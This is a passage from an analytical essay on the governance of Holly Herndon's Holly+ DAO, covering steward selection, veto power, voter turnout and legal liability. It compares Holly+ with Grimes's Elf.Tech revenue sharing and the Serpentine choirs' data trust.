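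Cotton and Tatar concluded that the DAO did not substantially decentralize decisions. Herndon chose who received tokens, in ways that favored people who could afford to collect her art, knew her personally or made music she admired. She and Never Before Heard Sounds had also settled the model's design and the terms of stewardship before anybody voted. Cotton and Tatar could not find out who the stewards were, locate the model's code, or learn whether Herndon had recorded the training vocals for Holly+ or taken them from her archive.

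Herndon wanted voters who knew her work, and an open sale would have let anyone with enough money decide what counted as an official Holly+ song. Cotton and Tatar also overstate the financial barrier. They define a DAO as a group whose members receive profits in proportion to their investment, which doesn't fit a token that Herndon gave away. A musician with no money and no connection to her could earn an invitation by submitting a track that the stewards accepted. So the stewards had some control over who joined. But Herndon had picked the first stewards, and groups that choose their own members tend to choose people like themselves.

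The complaint about secrecy is partly right. Herndon had named the first stewards to The FADER two years before the critique appeared, but that short list doesn't identify the hundreds who joined later. Ethereum publicly shows which accounts hold an ERC-20 token and how many each holds, but it doesn't attach names to the accounts. An outsider could therefore measure how evenly Herndon had spread the votes without learning who had them.

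### The agenda, the votes and the veto

Anyone could submit a song to the stewards, so outsiders had real influence on the agenda. But Herndon decided the larger questions. She had already set the revenue split and the division into seasons. She had also decided part of the treasury vote, which Cotton and Tatar overlook. Stewards could choose which tools to spend the money on, but the description of the Holly+ DAO on the auction site includes no way for them to propose spending it on something else, such as a lawsuit against a company that had copied the voice.

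A steward's voting power depended on how the tokens were distributed. If 300 stewards held one token each and Herndon and Dryhurst kept 400, the couple would outvote all the others combined. There is no evidence that they did this, but the auction site's rules don't rule it out.

Herndon could also veto an approval. She has said she may never do so, but an unused veto can still affect votes. Stewards who expect her to block an ugly song have little reason to approve it, and an observer would see only agreement. British monarchs, who last refused assent to a bill in 1708, have little power over legislation because a refusal today would cause a constitutional crisis, whereas Herndon would lose only some goodwill by blocking a song. The veto therefore gave her control over the uses she most wanted to prevent.

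While Herndon is alive, it seems right that she can veto uses of her voice she finds degrading, even if 299 of 300 stewards want them. The veto is more of a problem after her death. If her heirs inherit it, the people she hoped to bypass will make the final decision, but if it lapses, nobody can stop a majority that no longer cares about her standards.

Herndon had invited most of the stewards and written the rules, and the stewards judged the cases, so they were closer to a jury than to a parliament. This arrangement works only if the stewards take part, and many DAOs have had trouble getting their members to participate.

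### Turnout and concentration in other DAOs

DAOstack was a platform that let groups start a DAO without writing their own code. It raised $30 million in 66 seconds in 2018, and its last users left in 2023. *The rise and fall of DAOstack* is based on an analysis of the blockchain records of all 92 DAOs on the platform and on interviews with six of its core users, which lasted about an hour each.

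Half of the 92 DAOs had three members or fewer. Only 26 had at least one proposal and at least three voters, and the researchers merged related ones, leaving 23 organizations. Nine of those lasted more than a year. About 65 percent of members never voted, and an average of 8 percent of members voted on each proposal.

The researchers also counted the smallest number of members who together held more than half the voting power. In dxDAO, the most active group, 16 of 489 members were enough. Power was spread more evenly in Genesis Alpha, where it took 62 of 268. Power tended to be more concentrated in larger DAOs, but the correlation was modest (−0.36 between the number of members and the share of them needed for a majority).

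Herndon never sold VOICE tokens to the public, so a rich stranger could not buy control of Holly+ from her. But refusing a public sale doesn't make the original distribution equal. DAOstack members could not transfer their voting power, and usually received it when a DAO began or through a later proposal. In many of the larger groups, a few people still ended up with most of it.

The interviewees' complaints about money apply less to Holly+, whose stewards got their tokens for free. One interviewee called DAOstack "a rich men's game." Their accounts of lobbying are more relevant. They said that votes often depended on persuasion in chat groups beforehand, and one described people privately messaging members for support. A musician with friends among the Holly+ stewards would have had a similar advantage. All six interviewees had been closely involved in DAOstack and spoke after its decline,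 so they may have been unusually disappointed.

Low turnout could easily have affected Holly+ too. If it had 300 stewards with one token each and 8 percent voted, 24 people would vote and 13 could approve an official work. That might be acceptable if the 13 knew Herndon's music well. Eight percent may be too low an estimate, because most DAOstack groups ran blockchain projects, and listening to a song is more enjoyable than reading a budget proposal. But a DAO's size probably affects turnout more than the kind of work it does. In one small DAO run by the software cooperative dOrg, 76 percent of 25 members voted at least once. In a trial by the crypto company Kyber Network, only 1 percent of 4,946 members did. Holly+ could expect every steward to vote when it had only a handful, but not once it had hundreds.

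### The 2026 argument about large holders

In June 2026, crypto investors argued publicly about whether DAOs had failed. As Weiss reports, Ali Yahya of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that ten years of experiments had shown "direct democracy is a bad idea." Jake Brukhman, who runs the investment firm CoinFund, replied that governance had appeared almost everywhere except on the blockchain. Critics call the result "decentralization theater." Weiss's example is Polymarket, a site for betting on events, which settles disputed results by a token vote that a few large holders often decide. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, a paper in Management Science, analyzes the same conflict between large holders, known as "whales," and small ones.

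In *Democratic Voting in DAOs* (2026), the computer scientist Bryan Ford argues that DAOs need more democracy because good solutions cannot win votes dominated by entrenched wealth. DAOs could count people instead of tokens, but this is difficult online because one person can vote from fifty accounts. Token voting avoids this problem because splitting ten tokens among ten accounts doesn't create extra votes.

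Holly+ needed this protection much less. Herndon or the DAO had to choose each recipient before sending a token, so they could have kept a list of names and given each person one vote. Dishonest applicants might still have gotten in, especially once the group included many people Herndon had never met, but a membership secretary could have handled most of this without a blockchain.

DAOs still have defenders. Yahya himself expects founders to find better designs, and Simon Hudson's art DAO, Botto, is still running. Botto (2026) reviewed its 2025 plan, comparing what it had promised with what it had delivered and including financial information where available. The promises included governance reform and better reporting to members, so even a commercially successful art DAO saw problems in how it was run. A similar review from Holly+ would resolve most of the open questions about its treasury.

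Botto is only a partial precedent, however, because its members manage an artificial artist. Their bad decisions may produce a dull picture or lose money, whereas a bad decision by the Holly+ stewards could embarrass Herndon.

### Income from NFTs

Herndon needed collectors to keep buying approved works, but she launched Holly+ during the NFT boom of 2021, and the market collapsed the next year. Ether also fell, from about $3,000 in August 2021 to about $1,100 in mid-July 2022. A treasury that held 56 ETH throughout would have fallen in value from about $168,000 to $62,000. Converting the ether to dollars could have prevented this loss, but not the fall in demand for new works.

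The resale royalty was also uncertain, even though the percentages were fixed. An NFT's contract can usually specify a royalty but cannot force every marketplace to collect it, and several large marketplaces made royalties optional from 2022 onward. Botto's sales show that collectors have paid for AI art on a large scale, but not that people would keep buying songs by dozens of musicians in one singer's voice.

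Herndon told Zora Zine that she did not know whether NFTs could solve musicians' problems, and she mentioned poor access and "little mafias." She liked that one collector could pay for a recording that everybody could hear, which suits Holly+ because its tool is free. Streaming pays per play and, in her view, favors certain kinds of music, while a patron can support a strange piece that few people will play twice.

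In 2021 many critics also objected to how much electricity blockchains used. Herndon told The FADER that some of the figures on this were wrong. Ethereum changed its method of confirming transactions in September 2022 and cut its electricity use by more than 99 percent, so this objection mostly no longer applies.

### Who would answer a lawsuit

If an approved track contained a stolen sample, its owner might sue the musician, Herndon and the DAO. The auction site describes the DAO as "a decentralized international group of friends and supporters," which is not a legal form. In the United States, people who run a business together for profit without setting up a company can count as partners, and each partner can be personally liable for the business's debts. In 2023 a federal judge in California let a lawsuit go ahead on the theory that holders of tokens in the crypto platform bZx's DAO were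 partners. The suit was over the theft of $55 million from the platform.

Holly+ stewards could reasonably argue that they were not partners, because partners normally share profits and the season 1 rules gave stewards none. They might still have to pay a lawyer to make that argument, which someone who accepted a free token to help look after a friend's voice may not have expected.

A DAO can reduce this risk by becoming a legal entity, and Tally, which makes software for DAOs, reports that many of the most prominent ones are now choosing state charters. But members can lose some of their power as a result. Obol, a crypto project with a legal association behind it, told its token holders that the association was responsible for decisions and that their votes had always been advisory. If Herndon had set up a company to protect her stewards, its directors might have needed a veto of their own.

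### Sharing revenue without a vote

In 2023 the singer Grimes released an AI model of her voice through a website called Elf.Tech. Her reasoning resembled Herndon's. In Herrera (2026), *Grimes says AI can make music*, she describes sharing her voice as a way to feel free when voice cloning is already happening. Under the terms published by CreateSafe, the company behind the site, musicians own the recordings they make with the voice and give her an equal share of the master royalties, the income from a recording rather than from the underlying song. Selling a recording on a blockchain is optional, and musicians who do so must add her account to the sale.

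Grimes kept the power to approve releases. Music Business Worldwide's *TuneCore partners with Grimes to distribute AI collaborations* explains that the distributor TuneCore would check the royalty split and release a track only after she had approved it. *How we made an official GrimesAI banger*, by the research group Water & Music, reports that manual approval and release took four weeks for the group's song "Eggroll."

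*Pop Star Invites AI Imitation* reports that by 24 May 2023, people had made more than 15,000 vocal tracks with Grimes's voice model and submitted more than 300 finished songs to streaming services. Holly+ artists had sold 70 works in about a year. Grimes's numbers show that a singer can attract hundreds of songs without offering anybody a vote. They don't show which scheme worked better, because Grimes is much more famous than Herndon and a submission is not a sale.

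Dryhurst told Art Basel in 2024 that several artists had adopted an approach very similar to the Holly+ profit share. Imogen Heap has since licensed a model through the AI music company Jen, which returns 70 percent of revenue to participating artists, according to AI Musicpreneur. Large companies are now making similar offers. Information Age reports that musicians who opt in to a tool from Spotify and Universal will share the revenue from fans' AI covers and remixes. In September 2026, Warner Music said its artists and songwriters would share in revenue from the AI music company Suno (Axios, *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters*, 2026). As reported, none of these deals gives fans or fellow musicians a vote.

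### The choirs' data trust

Herndon and Dryhurst tried another way of sharing decisions in *The Call*, their 2024 exhibition at the Serpentine gallery in London. They recorded 15 British community choirs singing from a songbook the two artists had composed, and used the recordings to train choral AI models. The singers then had to decide who else could use the recordings, and on what terms.

*My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organizers asked the singers for their views. Ding, as an independent data steward, held video meetings for the singers and was their main contact. A survey drew responses from all 15 choirs. Only 4 percent of respondents were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model for the exhibition, but more than 25 percent were uncomfortable with other people training one. A single yes-or-no question about AI would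 have missed this difference. More singers wanted credit for their choir (92 percent) than for themselves (34 percent).

Next, the organizers used Polis, an online tool where people vote on short statements and can add their own. Its analysis found three opinion groups, one fairly permissive and two wary of commercial use and public sharing. Even so, 90 percent of voters agreed to share the recordings with users who followed the license. About 80 percent were interested in noncommercial sharing if users credited the choirs and passed on the same terms. The organizers planned to use these results in negotiations with AI developers.

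The project called this arrangement a data trust, though it rests on contracts. British law gives performers rights in recordings of their performances, so the singers could license those rights, which are more definite than a claim to a voice. One agreement pooled the rights and set conditions for later users. Solo singers could also sign a mandate allowing the project to exercise their data protection rights. A company, Serpentine LLC, would sign licenses and enforce the terms.

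Membership had a firmer basis here than in Holly+, because people gained a say by singing on the recordings. The singers' votes guided the negotiations, but the gallery's company held the power to sign. Removing the tokens did not solve low turnout either. Hundreds of singers took part in the project, but only 37 people cast the roughly 700 votes on Polis. Future Art Ecosystems' *Pioneering a Trusted Data Intermediary for AI Model Training*, the organizers' own summary, acknowledges difficulties with participatory decisions and with the law.

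Herndon's choice of contracts for *The Call* doesn't show how she judged the DAO, because that project dealt with other people's recordings. In Adobe Design's *Rethinking creativity in the digital era*, she says she followed *The Call* with *Star Mirror*, which again invited the public to train choral models.

### Whether smart contracts made it affordable

Herndon's claim that Holly+ would have been too expensive without the DAO is fair about payments, because a smart contract could split each sale automatically. TuneCore offered Grimes a comparable service for streaming royalties, but Herndon was selling single editions to collectors. However, a smart contract can split payments without a DAO whose members vote.

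The stewards saved Herndon a different kind of work. Cotton and Tatar's map lists the stewards' labor among the things Holly+ relied on. If volunteers reviewed hundreds of songs, she didn't have to pay for a team like Grimes's. She could have organized them with a mailing list, though a token may have made them feel more like members than people doing her a favor.

*The Call* supports her claim in one respect, because sharing decisions without crypto took a lot of paid expert work. The project had a grant-supported data steward, the backing of a public gallery and lawyers from two firms. But most of that work went into explaining the technology, finding out what the singers wanted and writing agreements that a court could enforce. A smart contract could have divided any income among the 15 choirs, but somebody would still have had to ask the singers which uses they would accept.
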